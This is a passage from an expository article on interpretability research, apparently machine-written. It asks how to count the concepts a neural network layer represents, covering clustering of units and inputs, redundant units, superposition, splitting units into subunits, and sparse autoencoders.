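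| Merge groups closer than | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | Every unit alone |
| 0.20 | 5 | Table lamps together |
| 0.35 | 4 | All lamps together |
| 0.50 | 3 | Lamps; bed and sofa; tree |
| 0.70 | 2 | Indoor things; tree |

All five rows describe the same layer, and each is a sensible way to divide it.

Some researchers choose the number of groups that gives the highest average silhouette score. An item's score is (b − a) ÷ max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other members of its own group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. NeurFlow uses this rule to sort the patches of a single unit, but the rule can't test whether one group would be best, since b doesn't exist when there is only one. The program therefore starts at two groups and divides the patches even if the unit responds to just one thing. Cao and colleagues state no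 rule for choosing the number of groups of units. Park and colleagues set that number indirectly, by trying several hashing settings and keeping middle values that gave coherent groups, which amounts to choosing a distance cut-off by eye.

Researchers have considerable freedom in choosing the number of clusters. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered about 210,000 word occurrences in news text by the activations they produced in a layer of the language model BERT. The silhouette score and another standard rule for choosing the number of clusters gave unreliable results, so the researchers fixed it at 1,000, which avoided both very large clusters and many tiny ones.

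Three annotators examined 279 of the final layer's clusters and found 243 (87%) meaningful. They also looked at 187 pairs of clusters that were next to each other in the merging order, and judged that 142 (76%) would make a meaningful larger cluster. For example, a cluster of American rock bands and a cluster of British rock bands combine into a cluster of rock bands. The annotators might therefore have found a much smaller number of clusters just as meaningful. Because the 1,000 is a setting of the method, it can't be taken as the number of concepts in BERT.

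### Grouping images instead of units

The BERT study also differs from the two image studies in what it clusters. In a table of activations with one row for each input and one column for each unit, NeuroCartography groups columns to find units that respond similarly, while Dalvi and colleagues group rows to find inputs that produce similar activations in the layer.

In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) grouped images that activate units in similar ways. They averaged each unit's activation map for each image, scaled every unit by its largest activation, and clustered the images by the resulting lists of numbers. They point out that NeuroCartography can find redundant units but is not meant to find concepts that a layer represents through many units at once.

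The number of groups of units in a layer can differ widely from the number of clusters of inputs. If each unit belongs to one group, a layer can't have more groups than units. BERT's layers have 768 units each, but Dalvi and colleagues divided the inputs to each layer into 1,000 clusters. The number of input clusters also depends on the inputs. Adding photographs of a new kind of animal may add a cluster even though the network hasn't changed.

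Rotating a layer can remove most of its matches between concepts and single units, but it doesn't change the distances between inputs. A method that groups inputs by plain distance, like the one in the BERT study, would therefore find the same clusters before and after rotation.

A small number of input clusters also doesn't mean that a layer has few concepts. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, looked for places in a layer's activation space where many ImageNet photographs lie close together. In a ResNet-152, the photographs formed a single cloud at layer 34 and two at layer 97, one for animals and one for objects. Clusters for individual classes appeared only around layer 140. The single cloud at layer 34 shows only that the photographs don't yet fall into separate kinds, and the layer's units may still respond to different things.

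### Clones in wide layers

If many units in a wide layer serve the same function, removing a large part of the layer should not hurt performance much. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) tested this on the last hidden layer of several networks. They kept a random subset of the units, set the others to zero, and measured the error without retraining. They repeated this with 500 random subsets of each size.

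Small subsets did badly. Above a certain size, however, a subset did about as well as a complete network of the same width, and it passed three further tests:

- It classified the training images with almost no errors.
- Weighted sums of its activations reproduced the activations of the whole layer almost perfectly.
- The small errors that remained in this reconstruction were nearly uncorrelated, like random noise.

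Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a clone. The table gives results for networks trained to tell odd from even handwritten digits (MNIST) or to classify small photographs into 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The row for clones that fit gives the width divided by the size of the smallest clone.

| | MNIST, odd or even | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the last hidden layer | 512 | 512 | 1,024 |
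| Smallest clone, in units | about 50 | about 100 | about 200 |
| Clones that fit in the layer | about 10 | about 5 | about 5 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 2 | 12 | 14 |

The minimum sizes are approximate. The paper's appendix gives 64 for CIFAR-10 and 128 for CIFAR-100, so each layer would have room for eight clones. The intrinsic dimension estimates how many numbers are needed to locate an image among the layer's activations. It is far smaller than the width, so a fraction of the units can replace the full set.

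Doimo and colleagues report that the number of clones grows in proportion to width once the layer is wide enough. This is largely because they calculate the number by dividing the width by the minimum clone size, rather than finding clones by clustering. If that size stays the same, the number must grow in proportion to width.

Above the minimum size, the gap between the error and its lowest level shrank in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of units, so four times as many units halve the gap. Averages of independent noisy measurements improve at the same rate, so the extra units seem to reduce noise rather than supply new features. In complete networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.2% with 128 units in the last hidden layer to 96.1% with 512, but such an increase does not prove that the wider layer represents more features.

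A clone is a copy of nearly the whole representation, so its units may respond to very different things, whereas the units in a NeuroCartography group all respond to much the same thing. Because clones are random subsets of units, no unit belongs to one clone in particular.

The test also can't show whether single units repeat concepts. If a layer of 200 units had 20 exact copies of each of ten concept units, a random 50 units would include all ten concepts about 98% of the time, so the layer would pass. But a layer would pass just as well if every unit were a different mixture of the ten concepts.

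Clones appeared only when the network fit its training images without errors and was trained with weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. The width of the earlier layers also mattered. Widening only the last layer of a narrow CIFAR-10 network left its test error about the same. Redundancy did appear when the earlier layers were widened and the last one stayed at 128 units, and as few as 16 units were then enough to fit the training set.

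ImageNet networks did not meet the first condition, zero training error. Doimo and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with up to 8,192 units in the last hidden layer, four times the usual number. Even the widest still got about 8% of its training images wrong, and half of its units were not enough to reconstruct the rest. Doimo's 2022 thesis names the same two conditions, zero training error and weight decay.

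Clones are therefore unlikely to explain the plateau in the widened AlexNets, which got only about half of their test scenes right and were probably far from fitting their training photographs. On ImageNet, even a much wider ResNet-50 does not have a spare copy of its representation. Many of the units labeled "dog" in an ordinary ResNet-50 may well therefore respond to different breeds or parts, although some could still be duplicates.

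### Adding numbers on a circle

Nobody knows every feature that a network could use for photographs. Small networks trained on modular addition are easier to check. They receive two whole numbers smaller than n and must give the remainder when the sum is divided by n. With n = 12, this is clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2.

In trained networks, a typical unit's response rises and falls as a wave when one of the inputs runs from 0 to n − 1. The number of times the wave repeats is its frequency, and only about n ÷ 2 frequencies exist, or 29 for n = 59. The network can find the answer by adding up waves. Each frequency f contributes cos(2πf(k − a − b) ÷ n) to the score of a possible answer k for the inputs a and b. The right answer gets 1 from every frequency. With n = 59, an answer that is off by one gets 0.99 from frequency 1, which is almost the same score, but −0.53 from frequency 20. Adding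 up a few frequencies is enough to separate the right answer from the others.

Grouping units by frequency gives a count without anyone having to set the number of clusters by hand. The groups still depend on how similarity is measured. Two units with the same frequency can have waves that peak at different numbers, so a method that compares top inputs, like NeuroCartography's first pass, would put them in different groups.

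McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, counted the frequencies learned by networks of several designs. The simplest, with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number, learned nearly all n ÷ 2 possible frequencies. Adding a second hidden layer, or a trainable step that first turns each number into a list of values, reduced this to a handful. In networks that learned only a handful, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues prove that about this many randomly chosen frequencies are enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones.

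In narrow layers, some units combined a main frequency with a weaker second one, and such mixtures became rarer as the layers got wider.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured how many units a network uses for this task, with n = 31. They took the overall size a of each unit's outgoing weights, since a unit with tiny outgoing weights hardly affects the answer, and calculated an effective number of units:

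effective number = (Σa)² ÷ Σa²

Four units with equal weights count as 4. If their sizes are 3, 3, 1 and 1, the effective number is 8² ÷ 20 = 3.2. The results for the first hidden layer are averages over three training runs:

| Width | Effective number of units | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30 | 94% |
| 64 | 59 | 92% |
| 128 | 101 | 79% |
| 512 | 205 | 40% |
| 1,024 | 268 | 26% |
| 2,048 | 332 | 16% |

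The wider layers use more units, but a smaller share of their total. These figures count units rather than distinct frequencies. Only 15 frequencies exist for n = 31, so if each unit follows one of them, many of the 332 units must share a frequency.

Sager and colleagues also removed units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least harm, and stopped just before test accuracy fell below 95%. On average, 70 units remained in a layer of 256 and 73 in a layer of 2,048. Much of the wide layer's larger effective number was therefore unnecessary for 95% accuracy.

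The task limits how many frequencies a network can learn, since it can't learn more than exist, but doesn't determine how many it does learn. McCracken and colleagues found that networks learned anything from a handful to nearly all of them, depending on the design.

The number of units in use depends even more on how the network learns. Sager and colleagues changed the training rule so that every unit received a learning signal of equal size. At a width of 2,048, this raised the effective number of units from 332 to 2,046, though the network still solved the problem with waves.

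They also found a plateau unrelated to the task. When they added layer normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's activations, the network used about 26 units at widths of 64, 256 and 1,024. Without it, the network used 61, 175 and 305. The cause was a trainable multiplier for each unit, which weight decay shrinks towards zero when the unit receives little learning signal. A count that stops rising with width, as in the widened AlexNets, can therefore result from the training method even when the task could support a higher count.

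## Concepts spread across several units

The counts so far cover concepts matched to single units or to groups of units that respond alike. A network can also represent a concept as a direction, which is a weighted mixture of several units, none of which matches the concept by itself. Superposition would make this common, because a layer with more features than units can't have a separate unit for every feature. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it.

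### Three features in two units

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into a narrower layer and then recover it. Some of the networks learned to represent three features in two dimensions, arranged like the corners of a triangle.

Suppose the three features are a lamp, a bed and a tree, each either absent (0) or present (1), and the layer has two units. It has no activation function of its own, so its activations can be negative:

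| Photograph shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 0 |
| Bed | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's row in the table, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only the lamp is present, the sums are 1 for the lamp and −0.5 each for the bed and the tree, so the network recovers all three values exactly.

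If the lamp and the bed are both present, their rows add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The sums are then 0.5 for the lamp, 0.5 for the bed and −1 for the tree, so the network recovers the right features at half strength. If all three are present, the rows cancel and the network recovers none of them.

The alternative is to give the lamp and the bed a unit each, leave out the tree and always guess its average value. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, this costs an average squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle costs 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³, since it fails only when features coincide:

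| Probability that a feature is present | Error without the tree | Error with the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

Superposition is therefore a bad tradeoff for common features and a very good one for rare, or "sparse", features. Most objects are rare in a large collection of photographs, so image networks seem likely to use superposition.

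Counting labelled units would miss one of the three features here. Unit 1 responds most strongly to lamps and unit 2 to beds, so both units get a label. No unit gets the label "tree", although the layer encodes trees as well as it encodes lamps and beds.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks whose narrow layer has an activation function, which makes features more likely to line up with units. With 100 features of intermediate rarity and 40 units, many units represented a single feature while others mixed several. The single-feature units tended to represent the features that mattered most for the task. If image networks behave similarly, concept counts mostly include a layer's important features and omit the minor ones.

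Many of the mixed units had one main feature and several weaker ones, and their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature. La Rosa and colleagues found something similar in a ResNet-18, where labels became less coherent once they included weaker activations.

### What superposition predicts about width

Widening a layer reduces the need for features to share units if the number of features stays fixed, but a wider layer may also learn more features. In a toy network with 400 equally important features and 30 units, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the width doubled the number of features the network learned. The ratio of features to units stayed the same, so sharing should decrease only when the width approaches the number of features worth representing.

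*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same trade-off between features in a different toy model, with qualitatively similar results on when features share dimensions.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested this more directly in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They generated 512 artificial features, each present in one out of 64 examples, so about eight were present at once. They compressed the features into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection, then trained a network with one hidden layer to recover the original values. The hidden layer's width ranged from 16 to more than 512 units. They called a unit monosemantic if one feature accounted for over 99.9% of its summed responses to the individual features.

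The number of single-feature units rose with width, as superposition predicts. Their share of the layer peaked when there were as many units as features and then fell, though Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised this share in the widest networks. The network's error fell with width until there were more units than features, and then hardly improved.

The number of single-feature units did not depend on width alone. One network with 1,024 units had 513 single-feature units, one each for 503 features and two each for five others. Networks of the same width trained with a lower learning rate had far fewer but reached the same error. Initializing the units with negative biases also produced many more single-feature units, usually with little or no loss in performance. Two layers can therefore perform a task equally well but have very different numbers of single-feature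 units, even when both are wide enough to give every feature its own unit.

The number of features present at once also matters. When Jermyn and colleagues made features so common that about 128 were present at once, twice the number of network inputs, almost no single-feature units remained.

These results make the plateau in the widened AlexNets harder to attribute to superposition. If widening mainly let features stop sharing units, the number of features with their own unit should have kept rising until every feature had one. Since the measured count levelled off, either AlexNet had few features left to separate, or its new single-feature units responded to things that aren't labelled in Broden.

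Comparing layers within one network is a poor test of the prediction. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) compares the last two stages of a ResNet and finds the units in the last stage clearly more polysemantic. The median unit there scores higher than three quarters of the units in the previous stage. The last stage is also twice as wide in the standard design, but it may be more polysemantic because it has more features to represent. High-scoring units in the earlier stage respond to textures and simple patterns, such as fur or latticework, while those in the last stage respond to object parts and other complex features.

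### Separating a unit's strongest images

If a unit mixes several features, the images that activate it most should fall into distinct groups. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) used these groups to recover separate directions from single units in a late, 2,048-unit layer of Inception V3, an image network trained on ImageNet. The study used 130 photographs from each class.

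For each unit, they took the 100 photographs with the highest average activation. They described each photograph by its activations on all 2,048 units, grouped similar photographs, and removed outliers and groups of fewer than five. Averaging the activations in each remaining group gave a direction in the layer.

Most of the units that O'Mahony and colleagues examined mixed features to some degree. Unit 35 responds to apples and to sports fields, and the method found a direction for each. It dropped a third group of three net-like images because the group was too small. Only 52 of the 100 photographs were left after this cleaning. Unit 16 responds to elliptical shapes, and the method found a single direction for it.

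As with groups of units, the number of directions depends on the distance cut-off. For example, unit 1 responds to underwater scenes, which the method divided into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral. With a larger cut-off, the two merged.

Eight people, three of them experts, then looked at images for directions from the first eight units. They always picked out the intruder, the one image from a different direction than the rest, and agreed with proposed labels 97% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the test had only ten questions and did not compare the directions with the original units. The images along a direction are also bound to look fairly alike, since the direction is the average of images that the network represents similarly.

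### Splitting a unit by its inputs

Images that look different can activate a unit for the same reason. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups a unit's strongest activations by the inputs that cause them. Each input to the unit contributes its activation times its weight, so every image patch has a list of contributions. The method clusters similar lists, then replaces the unit with one subunit per cluster.

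Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.8 for fur, 0.6 for strings and 0.5 for the colour brown, and responds to dogs and violins. The dog subunit gets the weight for fur, the violin subunit gets the weight for strings, and the two share the weight for brown equally:

| Image patch | Original unit | Dog subunit | Violin subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown dog | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| Brown violin | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

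The subunits always add up to the original activation, so the network's output stays the same.

Bağcı and colleagues applied this to the 768 units in the last block of DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer. They measured a unit's coherence by how similar the 100 images that activate it most strongly are in the network's own representation, on a scale where 100 means identical. Splitting the units into subunits raised average coherence from 36 to 65. Similarity measured with CLIP, a separate model, was also higher for the subunits' top images than for the units', at 68 compared with 60.

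As a control, the researchers divided each unit's weights into random groups. These random subunits scored much worse on all three interpretability measures than subunits grouped by inputs, so the benefit of grouping by inputs does not come only from having more subunits.

In one configuration, the algorithm found more than one group for 673 of the 768 units (88%), so most units in this layer may mix features. The number of subunits depends on the clustering settings, and the total was about four times the number of units in some experiments and about eight times in others. This total does not measure the number of concepts, because subunits from different units can represent the same concept, as Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge.

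### Clusters as directions in a whole layer

Both methods start from single units, so they can only find features that strongly activate some unit. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) instead searched a whole layer for directions and compared them with the units.

The experiment used an early layer with 256 units in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs. The K-means algorithm grouped the photographs into 128, 256 or 512 clusters by their activations, and the centre of each cluster served as a direction. The interpretability score was the average similarity between the five images that most activate a unit or direction. Similarity was measured automatically with LPIPS, which compares images using another image network's activations.

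The directions scored higher than the units, and their average score hardly changed with the number of clusters. So for the same layer, 512 clusters gave about four times as many directions as 128 did, with about the same average score.

Klindt and colleagues also divided the layer into the 128 units with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest. Directions found in the low-scoring half were about as interpretable as those found in the high-scoring half. This is good evidence that units without a clear meaning can still carry substantial structure.

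However, the gap between units and directions also appeared in an untrained network with random weights. Even in such a network, photographs with similar colours produce similar activations, so clusters of activations will contain similar photographs. A higher score for directions than for units therefore does not by itself show that training created features in superposition.

Colour best predicted responses in the untrained network, while class labels became better predictors after training. But in the trained network, directions still had the greatest advantage over units for colour and the smallest for class labels. The score agreed only moderately with human answers, and agreed best in early layers, so the result is weak evidence about late layers and object concepts.

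### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, usually small network that searches for many directions at once. It learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training it requires no concept labels and does not change the original network.

The first step is to run many images through the original network and record the layer's activations h for each image or patch. The encoder then calculates how strongly each dictionary entry is present:

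z = ReLU(Eh + b)

E contains one row of weights per entry, b contains one constant per entry, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, usually with a fixed length of 1, and c is another set of constants. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss:

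L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term measures how much the rebuilt activations differ from the original ones. The second penalises the total strength of the entries, which encourages the use of only a few. A larger λ gives sparser but less accurate descriptions. After training, researchers interpret an entry much as they would a unit, by looking at the images in which it is strongest.

Some newer versions replace the penalty with another rule. For example, a TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero.

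### Why a larger dictionary finds more entries

The triangle of lamp, bed and tree shows how the loss can favor entries that represent combinations of features. With three entries, one per feature, a photograph of a lamp and a bed activates two of them at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ even if the reconstruction is perfect.

We can also add an entry for each pair of features. The activations for a lamp and a bed together, 0.5 and 0.87, form a vector of length 1, so the single entry "lamp and bed" can rebuild them at a penalty of only λ. Neighboring directions among the six are 60 degrees apart, and an encoder can separate all six exactly by doubling the alignment with each direction, subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero.

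The larger dictionary has the lower loss, but the layer still has only three features. A person might interpret "lamp and bed" as a single concept, such as a bedroom, so a count of interpretable entries would be six for the larger dictionary and three for the smaller one.

Larger dictionaries can also capture real features that smaller ones had no room for. But Shi and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder can score well on common tests while splitting one of the network's features into several entries. Counting entries can't distinguish this splitting from the discovery of rarer features.

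In CLIP, the number of interpretable entries grows with dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* compares dictionaries with 1, 2, 4, 16 and 64 times as many entries as the layer has units. A layer in the standard version of that CLIP model has 1,024 units, so the largest dictionary has 65,536 entries.

The average score, based on how similar an entry's activating images are, stayed about the same as the dictionary grew. The main improvement came from replacing the original units with a dictionary of the same size. Since a larger dictionary had more entries above any cut-off, the number of interpretable concepts depends largely on the size the researcher chooses. If 30% of entries passed at every size, the count would rise from about 300 to almost 20,000 without any change to CLIP.

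The improvement at equal size is more informative because the number of directions matches the number of units. It suggests that CLIP's units are not the clearest directions in the layer.

### Results for DINOv2 and a supervised transformer

The *DUNE* paper compares seven kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same layer of DINOv2, each with 6,144 entries, or eight per unit. Besides coherence, Bağcı and colleagues measured how well the presence of a single concept predicts an entry's activation across held-out images, as a correlation. They also trained each autoencoder three times from different random starting weights and matched the entries between runs as closely as possible:

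| | Coherence | Correlation with one concept | Variation reproduced | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36 | 0.10 | 100% | – |
| Standard autoencoder | 19 | 0.11 | 48% | 13% |
| JumpReLU | 23 | 0.08 | 99.97% | 13% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.27 | 89% | 81% |
| BatchTopK | 51 | 0.30 | 89% | 59% |
| Matryoshka | 52 | 0.30 | 89% | 51% |
| Archetypal | 52 | 0.33 | 85% | 87% |
| Matching pursuit | 57 | 0.32 | 90% | 78% |
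| DUNE subunits | 65 | 0.34 | 100% | 92% |

Five of the seven autoencoders found directions that were more coherent than the units. The other two did worse than the units, so a learned dictionary is not always easier to interpret. The JumpReLU autoencoder reconstructed the layer's activations almost perfectly but had low coherence, perhaps because it used too many dictionary entries at once.

Even the best correlation is only 0.34. One concept may explain little of an entry's behavior across all images, even when the images that activate the entry most strongly share a clear theme. The same is true of units, whose correlation is 0.10.

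The low similarity between some runs also makes concepts hard to count. Retraining a standard autoencoder on the same activations produced an almost entirely different dictionary, so the entries in one dictionary can't all belong to a fixed inventory of what DINOv2 represents. The archetypal version, which is designed for stability, was much more consistent.

The training objective of the original network affects how well these methods work. Bağcı and colleagues asked three vision-language models which of two sets of most strongly activating images was more coherent. In a transformer trained to name the classes of ImageNet-21k, entries from the standard autoencoder won 49% of their comparisons with other methods, and the original units won 40%. In DINOv2, the autoencoder entries won 35% and the units won 43%. But the archetypal autoencoder did better than the units in both networks, so the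 choice of autoencoder can matter as much as the training objective.

These win rates compare methods within one network, so they don't show whether DINOv2 or the supervised network has more interpretable features. A fair comparison of feature counts across CLIP, DINOv2 and supervised networks would need the same images, dictionary size, autoencoder and cut-off for each.

### The effective number of features

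In the toy networks, Elhage and colleagues estimate how many features a layer holds, without choosing a dictionary, by adding up the squared lengths of the feature directions. This works because a represented feature has a length of about 1 and an ignored one about 0. For the triangle, the total is 3.

They also calculate the fraction of a dimension each feature occupies by dividing the feature's squared length by its total overlap with all features, including itself. For the lamp, this is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The three features therefore use 3 × 2/3 = 2 dimensions, which is the width of the layer.

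This calculation requires the feature directions, which nobody knows in advance for a trained image network. A learned dictionary provides estimates, but the result then depends again on the size of the dictionary.

Even when the directions are known, the number of concepts found depends on how one reads the features back. Suppose a layer has a single unit with an activation of 1 for a lamp and −1 for a bed. If the two rarely occur together, replacing negative values with zero recovers the lamp, and doing the same after flipping the sign recovers the bed. A linear readout can't do this because it can only multiply the activation and add a constant. According to Shi and colleagues, when two sparse features share one dimension, every linear readout leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained. They also report that if the readout replaces negative values with zero, the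 unexplained share approaches zero as the features become rarer.

So the same unit holds one feature or two, depending on the readout. Shi and colleagues propose measuring superposition as the number of features per dimension that a stated type of readout can recover to a stated accuracy. A single linear readout that must work for every combination of features needs a layer width that grows almost with the square of the number of features present at once. More elaborate methods that search for the sparsest explanation need a width roughly proportional to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor.

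### Entries that the network may not use

An interpretable dictionary entry describes a pattern in the activations, but later layers may not use that pattern. For example, if photographs of beaches happen to produce similar activations, a dictionary may contain a beach entry even though the network never uses that direction to compute its output.

One way to check how much of the result comes from training is to apply the same method to an untrained network. Klindt and colleagues did this, and they note that earlier work had found the same gap between units and directions in untrained language models.

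The second control keeps the trained network but limits what the dictionary can learn. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which the dictionary's directions could barely move from their random starting values. Autoencoders with these restricted dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. This is a serious problem for counts of interpretable entries, because a high score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

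Intervening on subunits gives stronger evidence that a model uses them. Bağcı and colleagues split units in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, and found the subunits that most supported a "yes" to questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?". Suppressing those subunits could remove the cake from the description. Over 2,960 pairs of images and objects, suppressing subunits tended to preserve more of the other objects than suppressing original units or autoencoder entries did. The model evidently uses the selected subunits, but the researchers selected them for their effect, so the result doesn't extend to every subunit that looks interpretable.

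### Better than random, but not the best

The rotation test on AlexNet compared single units only with random directions, which align poorly with any particular feature. In a layer of 256 units, their typical alignment is only 1 ÷ √256 ≈ 0.06, where 1 is perfect. A unit can easily exceed that and still be a poor match. In the triangle, unit 2 has an alignment of 0.87 with the bed, but it also responds negatively to trees.

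Klindt and colleagues added the activations of every possible pair of units in their ResNet-50 layer, creating mixtures that lie between single units and full random rotations. Most pairs were less interpretable than the better of their two units, which agrees with the rotation test. But a good fraction were more interpretable, and the largest gains involved units that scored poorly on their own.
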